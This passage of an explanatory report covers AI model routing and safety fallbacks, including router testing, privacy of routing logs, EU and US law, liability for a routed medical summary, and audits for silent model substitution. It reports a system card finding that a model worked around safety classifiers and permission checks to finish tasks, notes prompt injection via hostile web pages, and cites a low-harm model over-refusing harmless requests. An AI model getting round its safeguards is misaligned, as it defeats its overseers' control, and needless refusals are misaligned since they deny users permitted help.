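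The researchers' routers predicted harm from the text of the request. Their accuracy score, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.856 on requests from categories in the training data, but fell to 0.651 when the researchers tested them on categories left out of the training data.

The routers also almost entirely stopped switching between models when the categories were new. With familiar categories, the tuned router used more than one model in at least 59% of trials, and on average it did better than the best single model. With new categories and a choice of two models, it used both in only 0.5% of trials. With larger pools it always settled on one model, so the provider would in effect have been running a single-model service.

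Bhatti and Vaddina conclude that developers should test safety routers on categories they left out of the training data. A provider installs a safeguard partly to deal with misuse it hasn't seen before, and a test on familiar requests provides little evidence of how well the safeguard does this.

They also point out that a model with a low rate of harm can still be worse for innocent users. The model with the least harm refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. An overseer who looked only at harm would prefer that model without noticing the refusals.

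A router that chooses a model before an agent starts can't take account of what the agent later reads, such as a web page with hostile instructions. On one test of such attacks, even a perfect choice of model in advance would have reduced harmful outcomes by at most two percentage points, mainly because the safest model rarely failed.

### Handing over a conversation

When a developer tests a model on long conversations, the model has normally written all the earlier replies itself. After a fallback, the substitute continues a conversation that another model began. It may treat the earlier replies as its own and carry on with a plan that it would have refused to start. The study of mid-conversation switching described earlier doesn't show how often this happens, because it measured changes in test scores rather than safety.

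A router that judges each message separately can miss a danger that appears only over several messages. Someone might mention a bereavement in one message and ask about a medicine's maximum dose in another. Neither message would necessarily trigger a switch on its own, but a person who read both might be worried.

A model can also interfere with the safeguard. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks while trying to finish the user's task. These and related cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Testing the classifier on a fixed list of requests could not have revealed this behaviour, because it arises only when the model and the classifier run together.

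### What routing records reveal about users

Publishing a router's decisions is the most direct way to check it, but doing so can expose the people who made the requests. A router chooses a model based on what a request contains, so its choice can hint at the contents. Chen surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms, and found that at least six can record each request's model and sender without storing the text. Two of them, OpenRouter and LiteLLM, do so by default. In an OpenRouter organisation, every member can see which models the others used and when.

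Routing decisions reveal little about a user individually but more as they accumulate. Chen tried to distinguish users who often asked medical questions from users who never did, using 20 routing decisions per user. Given one user from each group, the method was right 71% of the time about which one asked medical questions. With a router that labels requests by subject, the figure was 92%, which Chen treats as an upper estimate. The medical labels came from an AI judge that failed Chen's accuracy check, so both results are exploratory.

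An employer could use such records to guess which employees ask about their health, even after promising not to store their messages. Records of safety fallbacks would reveal even more if they included the reason for the switch, such as "biology".

For requests of similar length, Chen's most successful defence makes the router send the same share of every category to the strong model. With accurate labels, it removed the difference between categories on real traffic, and on a benchmark it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A safety router can't use this defence, because its purpose is to treat some categories differently.

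This is a good reason not to publish routing records for individual users, or to give them to everyone who administers a service, but it doesn't justify withholding totals. An overseer can calculate the system's rate of harm from the number of harmful test requests each model received and how it answered them, without seeing any customer's records.

### What an overseer needs

The best single piece of evidence is a test of the whole service, with the router, classifiers and substitute models all running. If the service complies with none of 3,000 harmful test requests, an overseer can be about 95% confident that it would comply with less than 0.1% of requests drawn from the same mix.

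The system's rate depends on how requests are divided between the models, so each model still has to be tested separately. If B handled only 300 of those requests, its own rate could be as high as 1%. If a later update then sent B half the harmful requests, the system's rate could rise to 0.5% or slightly more, even though neither model had changed.

The table sets out what the two companies have published.

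| What the claim needs | OpenAI on GPT-5.3-Codex | Anthropic on Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the service as people use it | Outside testers used earlier models, and the monitor blocked requests instead of rerouting them | The system cards state which version each test used |
| The classifier's misses | Recall on a difficult test set | No miss rate in the announcement of the biology update |
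| False alarms | Precision on the same set | Fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, including justified ones |
| The substitute's answers to rerouted requests | No separate test | In cybersecurity, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 |
| Effects of the handover | No test | The September system card has a section on the impact of fallback |

Some of Anthropic's launch results also came from a setting that its own products don't use by default. Anthropic reported that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but it ran that test with flagged requests blocked, whereas in its products Opus 4.8 would normally answer them. The June system card reports a more relevant result, which is that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because of the fallback. An overseer who considers Opus 4.8 safe enough can accept Fable 5 in this area,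 as long as the classifiers keep working.

Anthropic also supplies much of what the worst-case rule requires, because it ran many of its tests on Mythos 5, the version without the extra safeguards. It judged that this version could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. The worst case is therefore unacceptable, so the claim that Fable 5 is safe for general use depends on its classifiers. The lack of a miss rate for the new biology classifier is more serious here than it would be for a router that only saves money.

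Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment (whether it deceives users or helps them misuse it) is less complete as evidence about the product. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and said Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That is reasonable for sessions without a fallback. When a session does fall back, Opus 4.8 writes part of the conversation, so its alignment and the handover also matter. Anthropic has evidently recognised the problem, since the June card includes a section on investigations of Fable with its safeguards on, and the September card's alignment assessment includes a section on fallback. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes rerouting as a safeguard but doesn't report how the service behaves after a switch.

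Safety evidence can become outdated quickly. Within two months of Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had replaced a cybersecurity classifier, retrained the biology classifier and changed the substitute model for biology from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Evidence from one product also may not apply to another. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex. Safeguards also vary within the API, where OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for organisations whose data it doesn't retain. A safety claim for a routed system should therefore name the product, models and classifier versions it covers, and the provider should retest the system when any of them changes.

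## Legal duties and responsibility for a routed answer

A safety claim should name the models it covers, but few laws require this. None of the main EU and US rules on AI, consumer protection, data protection or finance expressly requires a provider to tell users which model produced an answer. Some still affect routing because they require companies to keep logs, deliver what they promised or control where personal data goes. They also help determine who is responsible for harm caused by a routed system's mistakes.

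### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as recruitment and credit assessment. Other systems are high-risk because they belong to products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices (National Law Review, 2026). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

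| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | The system can log events automatically | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Instructions state the tested accuracy and any planned changes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | They keep the logs they control for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
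| 25 | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | They agree in writing on information and technical access | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact with people | People learn that they are dealing with an AI | August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate content | Software can detect that an AI made the content | August 2026, or December 2026 for systems already on the market |

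None of these articles lists the serving model among the things a company must disclose or record.

Article 50 of the AI Act already applies, and breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. But the notice it requires only has to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that people must learn of the "artificial, non-human nature" of whatever is answering them. A chatbot that announces itself as an AI meets this requirement no matter which model replies. A model name alone probably wouldn't, since the guidelines reject statements that mention only the underlying technology.

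The Commission says the notice should help people decide how far to trust an answer and avoid relying on it too much. That purpose would also support naming the model, but the duty doesn't require it. The guidelines come closest in their advice that AI agents should identify themselves as AI to the people instructing them at key steps, including when they rely on another AI system's output. Even then, the agent doesn't have to name the other system.

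There is a good argument that a high-risk system that routes between models must log which model handled each request, although no regulator or court appears to have ruled on this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs must record events that help to identify risks and "substantial modifications", which are changes that the provider did not plan for when it first assessed the system and that affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The article prescribes specific log entries only for remote biometric identification, and these do not include the model's name. But if a router can send requests to a model that nobody assessed, a log without model names could not show when that happened.

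The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what a provider must tell deployers, including the accuracy they can expect and known circumstances that may affect it. Suppose a tool's main model is right 98% of the time and its fallback 92%. If the fallback handles a fifth of requests, and those requests are typical, the system's expected accuracy is 96.8%. A provider that stated 98% in its instructions would overstate the system's accuracy, because that figure covers only the main model.

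Providers have a duty to keep only the logs under their control (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and the same limit applies to deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). If only the company that runs the model knows which version answered, that record may fall outside both duties. The written agreement under Article 25 could close this gap, and since the July amendment a company can be fined for breaching the Article 25 duty. But the article leaves the details to the parties, so a vendor has to ask for the name of the model that answered.

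Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. Adding its own router could count as such a modification. The original provider must then help the hospital, for instance by describing the system's known limitations and failure modes. If the vendor adds the router, the vendor remains the provider and has to judge whether the change is substantial. If it is, the system needs a new assessment. Guidelines on what counts as substantial were still in preparation in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

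High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from most of the duties unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. This gives vendors of older products a reason to describe adding a fallback model as routine maintenance.

### Naming one model and serving another

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive practices. Under the test restated in FTC (2016), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do or decide about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

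A subscriber might pick model A from a menu and receive an unlabeled answer from model B. The menu is a representation about which model will answer, and a reasonable person would believe it. The difference is probably material if A costs more or the provider advertises it as its best model. The FTC's 1983 policy statement lists bait and switch and failure to perform promised services among the practices the agency had found misleading or deceptive, and serving B at A's price resembles both.

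The case is much weaker if the subscriber chose an automatic setting, because the name suggests that the service will choose the model. An alias such as "latest" likewise implies that the model will change. If the provider switches only for safety and labels each switched answer, it is hard to see who would be misled. Disclosure on a help page protects the provider less, since fine print may not correct a misleading impression, according to the 1983 statement.

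*FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a 1965 Supreme Court case, suggests that undisclosed routing could be deceptive even if B's answer was just as good. According to *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, a television advertisement for a shaving product appeared to show real sandpaper but used a plexiglass substitute without saying so. The Court treated the hidden substitution as deceptive whether or not the product could really shave sandpaper. However, the advertisement was meant to persuade people to buy, while an unlabelled answer reaches someone who has already subscribed. The FTC would therefore have to show that the label affects a later decision, such as whether to renew.

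In July 2026 the FTC proposed applying the same test to companies that steer their AI systems' answers, with public comments open until 31 July. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026) argues that steering answers against consumers' reasonable expectations may deceive them, and that truthful statements about the model's aims may prevent this. The proposal is mainly directed against state AI laws. It singles out Colorado's and cites an executive order by President Trump.

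The reasoning could still apply to routing. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) summarises the target as outputs distorted towards undisclosed objectives, "including ideological agendas", so other objectives could also count. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) predicts that the agency will look at whether developers are open about the objectives their systems pursue. Saving money is such an objective if a router favours the cheaper model while users expect the best available answer. Anthropic's first restriction on Fable 5 also had an aim that users would have learned about only from the system card. But a policy statement describes how the agency intends to enforce existing law and doesn't create a duty to name models.

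### When the request goes to another company

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates which company handles personal data, whatever model the company runs. When a hospital uses an AI vendor, the hospital is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor is its processor. Under Article 28, the vendor can't bring in another processor without the hospital's written authorisation. The hospital can approve each company by name or give a general authorisation. With a general authorisation, the vendor must tell the hospital about any new company in advance so that the hospital can object.

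If the vendor routes requests to a model run by another company, it needs the hospital's authorisation before sending the first one, even if that model serves only one request a month. The vendor must also bind that company to the same data-protection duties, and remains fully liable to the hospital if the company breaks them. These requirements don't apply when the vendor switches between models on its own servers. Further rules apply if the data leaves the EU.

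In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that people who ask are normally entitled to know who actually received their personal data. A list of authorised companies shows only who might have received it, so a vendor whose router chooses among several companies needs a record of where it sent each patient's data. This is the closest that existing rules come to requiring a record for each answer, although the record identifies only the company, not the model.

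### Banks and brokers

US bank regulators advised banks in 2011 to keep an inventory of their models, validate them independently and hold vendors' models to similar standards. In April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank must still manage a chatbot's risks under its general duties, but the new guidance contains no recommendation to record which language model answered a request.

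FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, suggests in its 2026 oversight report that firms using generative AI keep logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. The suggestion creates no new legal requirement and gives a broker's client no right to see the model's name. The records are for the firm and its examiners.

### Contracts that permit changes

Where no rule requires disclosure, what a customer can demand depends mostly on the contract. *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a report on mismatched model names from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, cites lawyers who say AI models are usually services rather than goods. This makes traditional warranties for goods hard to apply, so clear contract terms matter more.

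Providers offer different degrees of stability, according to Schmalbach's April 2026 survey of their documentation. Google distinguished stable models, which usually don't change, from "latest" aliases, which it switches to other models after giving notice. Anthropic tied its commitments for priority capacity to a specific model version. Amazon offered a router but warned that it might not choose well in specialised cases. A customer who ignores that warning and uses the router for medical documents has taken on part of the risk.

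Consumers in the EU have some protection against open-ended terms. Under Directive 2019/770, a company that supplies a digital service over time can make changes beyond those needed to keep it up to standard only if the contract gives a valid reason. The company must explain the change clearly and make it at no extra cost to the consumer. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for the consumer, the company must give advance notice, and the consumer can usually cancel within 30 days. Retiring a popular model fits this rule fairly well, but routing that was already part of the service when the consumer signed up is harder to classify as a change.

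Business customers mostly have to negotiate their own protections. If a contract lets the vendor "update or replace" its models, a swap is not a breach, but the clause is no evidence that the replacement works. Suppose a hospital needs six weeks to test a new model and the vendor gives four days' notice, as DeepSeek planned to. The hospital must then use an untested model or do without the tool for 38 days. A better contract would list the approved models, allow time for testing, require the tool to return an error when no approved model is available, and require each document to include the name of the model that served it.

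### A missed drug interaction

Such terms can make a clear difference when something goes wrong. Suppose a hospital licenses a tool that drafts discharge summaries, which list a patient's medicines for the patient and their family doctor, and flags dangerous drug combinations. The hospital tests the tool with model A and approves it. When A is overloaded, the vendor's router sends a request for a summary to model B without notifying anyone. The patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a ward doctor has added clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect. B's draft lists both drugs with no warning. A clinician signs it, and a week later the patient returns with serious bleeding.

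Asking who is responsible for an injury combines several questions, because someone may have caused it without being able to foresee it, or foreseen the danger without being able to prevent it. Someone who did nothing wrong may still owe the patient an explanation.

It is uncertain even whether the switch to B caused the miss, because A might have missed the interaction too. Suppose tests show that A misses 1% of dangerous interactions and B misses 6%. A would then miss at most one in six of the interactions that B misses, so the chance that the switch caused this miss is at least five in six. If B missed only 1.5%, the chance could be as low as one in three. Both figures assume that the router sent B a typical case.

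**The developer of model B** made the model that produced the faulty draft. If the developer sells general access, it probably didn't know that the hospital had approved only A, and it had no practical way to stop this request. It could foresee that B sometimes leaves out warnings, and it owes the vendor an honest account of B's known weaknesses. It would carry much more responsibility if it had advertised B for clinical work despite having poor test results, or had itself replaced A with B behind an alias.

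**The vendor that operates the router** chose B as the fallback when it could have made the tool return an error instead. It knew, or could easily have asked, which model the hospital had tested. It couldn't have predicted this particular omission, but knowing that a model nobody had tested for the job might miss more interactions is enough to make it responsible. The vendor owes the hospital the fullest explanation, including why the switch happened and which other summaries B wrote.

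Nobody at the hospital could have stopped the switch that evening, but months earlier the hospital could have foreseen that a cloud service might change and insisted on a list of approved models. Its position is worse if the vendor's software returned B's name with each summary and the hospital's own system discarded the name. The hospital owes the patient an explanation and has to look for other patients at risk, which is much easier with a record of which summaries B wrote.

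The clinician was the last person who could have prevented the injury. The drug interaction is well known, and a careful check of the medicines would probably have caught it. But the hospital bought the tool partly so that clinicians could spend less time on such checks, and nothing on the screen suggested that this draft needed more checking than the previous day's. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made fewer correct decisions when they saw a wrong prediction from an AI, so a clinician's signature is a weak safeguard against a confidently worded mistake. The clinician owes the patient an honest account of what they checked, but can't explain a model switch they didn't know about.

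The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the clinician's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The clinician tends to get the blame because their name is on the document, even though they had less control over the choice of model than anyone else involved.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Each party can truthfully defend itself by pointing to another. The developer didn't choose the use, the vendor didn't sign the summary, the clinician trusted an approved tool, and the hospital never approved B. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to identify anyone who is responsible for it.

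The defences fail because holding one party responsible doesn't have to make the others less responsible. Even if the clinician signed without reading, the vendor's decision to use an untested fallback was just as careless. Courts divide damages into shares that add up to 100%, but blame doesn't have to be divided that way.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias went further in 2004, arguing that no one can fairly be blamed for some of the harms caused by machines that learn. Matthias reasoned that we can fairly blame people only for what they could control and foresee, and that the makers and operators of such a machine cannot fully predict or control what it will do. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. Nobody wrote a rule making B omit a warning about warfarin, and perhaps nobody could have predicted that it would.

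People are often responsible for a risk even when they can't predict the accident. A haulage company that sends out lorries with untested brakes is responsible for the danger, even though it doesn't know which lorry will crash. Similarly, people at the vendor decided in advance to let an untested model draft medical documents, and they could have changed that decision. Whoever sets the routing policy therefore has the most important control in this case, and the unpredictability of language models is a reason to set that policy more carefully.

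Someone decided that B would be among the available models, and could have removed it for medical customers. That remains true if, as Matthias's defenders could argue, modern routers learn too, and no employee decided to send this summary to B because the vendor trained the router on thousands of past requests. The vendor does not always decide which models are available. Schmalbach notes that Microsoft's router lets customers choose a mode that favours cost, quality or a balance of the two. A hospital that selected the cheapest mode for discharge summaries would have set an important part of the policy itself.

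If the warning was still missing after the hospital had tested both models, the vendor had labelled the draft and the clinician had checked it with reasonable care, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. The patient would still be owed an explanation, and the law can provide compensation without blame. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise from later changes under their control, such as software updates, and replacing the model behind a product would seem to count as such a change.

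### What silence and disclosure change

A vendor that stays silent about routing bears more responsibility for an injury than one that discloses the routing, even when the router, the models and the injury are the same. The silent vendor keeps all its own power to prevent the harm, but the hospital and the clinician lose the chance to use theirs, because they can't refuse a model they don't know about or check its work more carefully.

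A vendor's silence about switching models does not shift all responsibility away from the hospital. A hospital that never asked about fallbacks, or discarded the model names it received, contributed to its own ignorance. If it knew about the fallback, model B, and failed to tell its staff, the hospital is responsible for the clinician's not knowing. Failing to disclose the switch contributes to an injury only if someone would have acted differently with that information. If the hospital would have used model B that night anyway, the vendor's secrecy was still wrong, but it did not cause the patient's bleeding.

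Vague disclosure can also be unfair to clinicians because it leaves them with too much to check. Suppose the hospital discharges 200 patients a day, the fallback model, B, writes 20 of the summaries, and a full manual check of a patient's medicines takes ten minutes. If the vendor's terms state only that any summary may come from another model, cautious clinicians would have to check all 200, which would take more than 33 hours a day. Labelling each summary with the model that wrote it would reduce this to the 20 from B, or three hours and 20 minutes. If the vendor lets the hospital turn off the fallback, doing so would remove the extra checks, but some patients may wait for a summary on a busy evening.

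Disclosure should shift responsibility only as far as it gives the other party something practical to do. The general warning doesn't meet this standard, because it gives the hospital a task it can't perform, even though the vendor can cite it in court. The label meets it only if the clinicians have three hours to spare. A patient who reads "drafted by model B" at the bottom of the page can do almost nothing with it, so telling the patient relieves neither the vendor nor the hospital of responsibility.

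The European Commission's guidelines similarly treat a notice that a user is dealing with an AI as insufficient if it appears only in terms and conditions.

### The summary as evidence

If the patient sues, somebody has to prove where the summary came from. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party to offer enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can do this by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. 商傳媒 reports a worry that routing will prevent this kind of proof, because a lawyer may not be able to identify which model, version or numerical precision produced a text.

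Whether it matters which model wrote a text depends on what the text is supposed to prove. To prove that the hospital gave the patient a summary without a warning, the patient needs only the document and a witness or record showing that the hospital issued it, regardless of which model wrote it. If a party instead offers an AI's output as correct, such as an estimate of how much blood the patient lost, the court needs some reason to think the system is accurate. Test results for model A don't help if model B made the estimate. The same problem arises if the vendor's expert reruns the patient's records through the tool a year later and gets a perfect summary. Unless the expert used the same version of B with the same settings, the rerun shows little about what happened that evening.

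Evidence rules could also make these details more important. In August 2025, the US federal judiciary's rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the reliability standards for expert testimony. In India, section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the 2023 evidence law, requires a certificate that identifies an electronic record, describes how it was produced and gives details of the device involved. The section doesn't mention AI models, and a certificate that names only the hospital's computer may omit the model on a distant server.

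A missing record can also decide who wins a case. Suppose B writes 10% of the hospital's summaries and the error rates are the same as before. Of every 1,000 dangerous interactions, A then handles 900 and misses 9, while B handles 100 and misses 6. If the patient can show only that the tool missed an interaction, the chance that B wrote the summary is 6 in 15, or 40%, and the chance that the switch caused the miss is between 33% and 40%. In an ordinary civil case the patient has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so a claim based on the switch would fail on these figures. If a record shows that B wrote the summary, the chance that the switch caused the miss is at least 83%. Courts are wary of deciding cases on statistics alone, but a vendor that keeps no record still benefits from the uncertainty.

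The Product Liability Directive removes some of that benefit. A court presumes that a product was defective if the injured person presents a plausible claim and the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to produce. The manufacturer then has to prove otherwise. But a company can't produce a log it has deleted. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A vendor that deletes its logs after six months will have erased the serving model's name before many patients have spoken to a lawyer.

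## How to establish which model answered

A lawyer who wants to know which model wrote a patient's discharge summary has to start with the provider's or vendor's records, because the routing happened on their servers. If the records are missing or the lawyer doubts them, the alternatives are to test the service from outside or to use hardware that can prove which model it ran.

### Route receipts

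Schmalbach proposed a standard record for this purpose in May 2026, called a route receipt. It is a compact account of how a service handled one request, and it has ten required fields. Four identify the format, the receipt, the request and the time. The other six cover:

- whether the model name was fixed or an alias;
- whether a fallback occurred;
- whether a safety measure intervened;
- the general region where the service processed the request;
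- whether the answer was complete;
- which details the provider has withheld.

The specification makes the names of the requested and serving models optional in a receipt, along with the level of computing effort, the tools used and the chain of companies that handled the request. A receipt could therefore meet the specification without naming the model that answered. A hospital or an evaluator that wanted the name would have to require those fields in its contract.

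A receipt can also rule out possible causes of an error. In Schmalbach's invented case of Northstar, whose contract summary omitted an exception, the receipt shows that the service didn't fall back to another model or truncate the contract. The engineers can then check whether the exception was in the six passages the tool retrieved, and rerun the request on the version they had tested.

Different people would see different parts of the same receipt.

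| Audience | What they would see | What they would not see |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Short labels, such as "fallback occurred" or "model changed" | Safety thresholds, router scores, the chain of companies |
| Developers | The serving model or its class, tools used, broad reasons for a fallback | Pricing rules, exact routing weights, details that help people evade safeguards |
| Administrators | Totals, such as fallback rates, changes of region and signs of probing | Exact routes, unless access controls are strict |
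| Auditors | The full receipt where allowed, with the reason for each omission | Some safety details, except in a controlled setting |

The provider has to mark and explain each detail it hides. Otherwise, a blank field could mean that no fallback happened, that the provider doesn't record fallbacks, or that it is concealing one.

On 29 April 2026, Schmalbach checked the documentation of eight platforms and software packages for running models. None described a complete receipt that could accompany an answer outside the provider's own systems, though most offered parts of one. Amazon's prompt router returned the name of the model it had chosen, and OpenRouter returned the name of the model that answered after a fallback. Microsoft documented no record of the route for individual answers. Schmalbach did not check live responses, so a platform may have returned more than it described.

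### What Anthropic's API returns

Anthropic's API has since come closer to a receipt, at least for fallbacks. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a feature, still in beta, that lets the API retry a declined request on another model. The response then contains three relevant records:

- A field called "model" names the model that produced the returned message.
- A fallback marker shows where one model's output gives way to another's, and names both models and the category of risk behind the refusal.
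- A usage list has an entry for each attempt, with its model and the number of tokens it read and wrote.

In the documentation's example, Fable 5 reads 535 tokens and declines without writing anything. Opus 4.8 then reads 412 tokens and writes 264. The main usage figures cover only Opus 4.8's attempt, so a developer needs the list to see both attempts. The guide to Inspect, a testing program, says the API leaves out the category, but it may describe an earlier version of the feature.

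Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers this kind of fallback. If the requested model is overloaded, the API returns an error, so a developer who sees the marker knows that a capacity shortage didn't cause the switch. Under the default setting, Anthropic chooses the substitute for each category. It doesn't publish those choices model by model, so developers who need to test the substitute beforehand should name their own.

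### Two cases that mislead a simple log

Two models can each write part of the same answer. Many products stream answers, displaying the text as the model writes it, and the stream begins with the name of the model that started the answer. If Fable 5's classifier stops it partway through, Opus 4.8 continues from the text written so far, and the fallback marker shows where it took over. A program that saves only the name at the start would attribute the whole answer to Fable 5.

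If the developer requests the answer all at once instead of streaming it, the API discards Fable 5's partial text, and Opus 4.8 answers without seeing it. Opus 4.8 writes the whole answer, although the usage list still includes Fable 5's abandoned attempt. A label that names only Opus 4.8 is therefore accurate, whereas the streamed answer needs a label that names both models and shows where the switch happened.

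The second case arises later in the conversation. For about an hour after a fallback, the API keeps a record of which model took over and can send later requests straight to it, to avoid paying for another attempt that the classifier would probably stop. The answers to these requests have no fallback marker, because no model declined the requests. If the classifier stops the third of ten requests and the conversation ends within the hour, the substitute could write the last eight answers, and only the first of those would have a marker.

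A program should check both the "model" field and the usage list for every answer. A fallback entry appears in the list even if the last substitute also refused, so the entry alone doesn't show that a substitute answered. Anthropic also warns that the API may try the requested model again at any time, so the developer can't assume that the substitute will keep answering until the hour is up.

### Asking the model its name

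Users who can't see such records often ask the service which model is answering. The model's reply is based on its training or on hidden instructions the provider adds to the conversation, and the model can't check that reply against the server it runs on.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked four open models, and copies with reduced numerical precision, questions about their identity 500 times each. The answers were only broad, such as the name "Gemma" and its developer, Google DeepMind. When the researchers asked about size or precision, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction telling three of the models that they were Meta's LLaMA made their answers much less accurate. So a provider could often disguise a substitute with a one-sentence hidden instruction, or could recognise identity questions and send them to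 the genuine model.

Honest services can also give confusing answers. In *All my GPT-5.6 windows reverted to 5.5 Thinking for 3 days*, ChatGPT subscriber Phoebe2 concluded that OpenAI had switched the whole account to an older model, because the model now identified itself as GPT-5.5 Thinking in conversations set to GPT-5.6. It also gave its training cutoff as August or December 2025 instead of February 2026. August and December could not both be correct if a single model was answering, so the self-reports were unreliable even if OpenAI had made the switch.

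### Disputed labels in ChatGPT

Other subscribers have looked for better evidence in the data that ChatGPT sends to their browsers. Their posts on OpenAI's forum are allegations, based on records from accounts that outsiders can't inspect.

In a May 2026 thread, *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a translator reported that their data export listed GPT-5.5 Thinking as the default model but GPT-5.4 Thinking as the "resolved" model for every message. Another user thought this might be a display bug. In August, a Pro subscriber started the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* and posted a network log showing that a request for GPT-5.6 Pro had resolved to GPT-5.5 mini.

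Some users made the more serious claim that the visible label was false. A Plus subscriber wrote in *ChatGPT is silently downgrading to mini models* that the interface showed GPT-5.6 while the network data showed the mini model. Someone in the Pro subscriber's thread said that hovering over answers from the mini model brought up the label "5.6 Sol used". In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a user said that the downgrade had been silent at first but that a banner about account security now appeared.

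In the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, OpenAI replied that its team had worked on improving the behaviour. It said it may temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity, even on a paid plan, and that it could not give details of these checks. It then closed the thread. The reply confirms that such limits exist but doesn't address whether the label was wrong.

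The users' evidence is better than a model's self-report, and several people described the same mismatch. But they are inferring what "resolved" means from its name, and that value may not always identify the model that wrote the answer. At least one subscriber, who had selected GPT-5.5 Pro, reported in *Web & Mobile App* that the label correctly showed that GPT-5.3 mini had answered. If the August allegations are true, those users would have been better off without the label, because it gave them a reason to stop checking.

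### Comparing a service with a reference model

When a provider's records are unavailable or in doubt, an auditor can run a black-box audit, which means sending requests to the service and examining only its answers. The auditor compares these answers with those of a reference, such as a copy of the claimed model on the auditor's own computer.

The comparison has to be statistical because a model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. Turning off the randomness doesn't make an exact comparison reliable. When Cai and colleagues did this for two open models, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies in 100 prompts, probably because the hardware and software did the arithmetic slightly differently.

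An honest provider can also use different settings. The most important is temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, so the first word now has a probability of

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%.

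If a provider runs a model at a temperature other than 1, an auditor whose reference copy runs at 1 would notice a difference even though the model is the same. Providers may also penalise repeated words, exclude unlikely ones or add hidden instructions, often without documenting it.

Cai and colleagues showed in April 2025 that subtle substitutions are hard to detect. They trained text classifiers to tell several models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 answers from each. Earlier researchers had used such classifiers to tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but accuracy on the 8-bit copies was between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. Test scores were also little help, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

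A statistical test can also compare two sets of answers token by token. When dishonest services took 20% of their answers from an 8-bit copy of the model, the test caught only about 5% of them, the same as the share of honest services it wrongly flagged.

A more sensitive test uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. Providers can defeat this test by not reporting the probabilities, and in March 2025 Anthropic reported none. The auditor also needs a copy of the claimed model, which rules out testing closed models such as GPT and Claude.

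### How many requests a test needs

A provider that replaces only some answers is harder to catch. Suppose it secretly sends 5% of requests to a substitute. The chance that 60 requests include at least one substituted answer is

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%.

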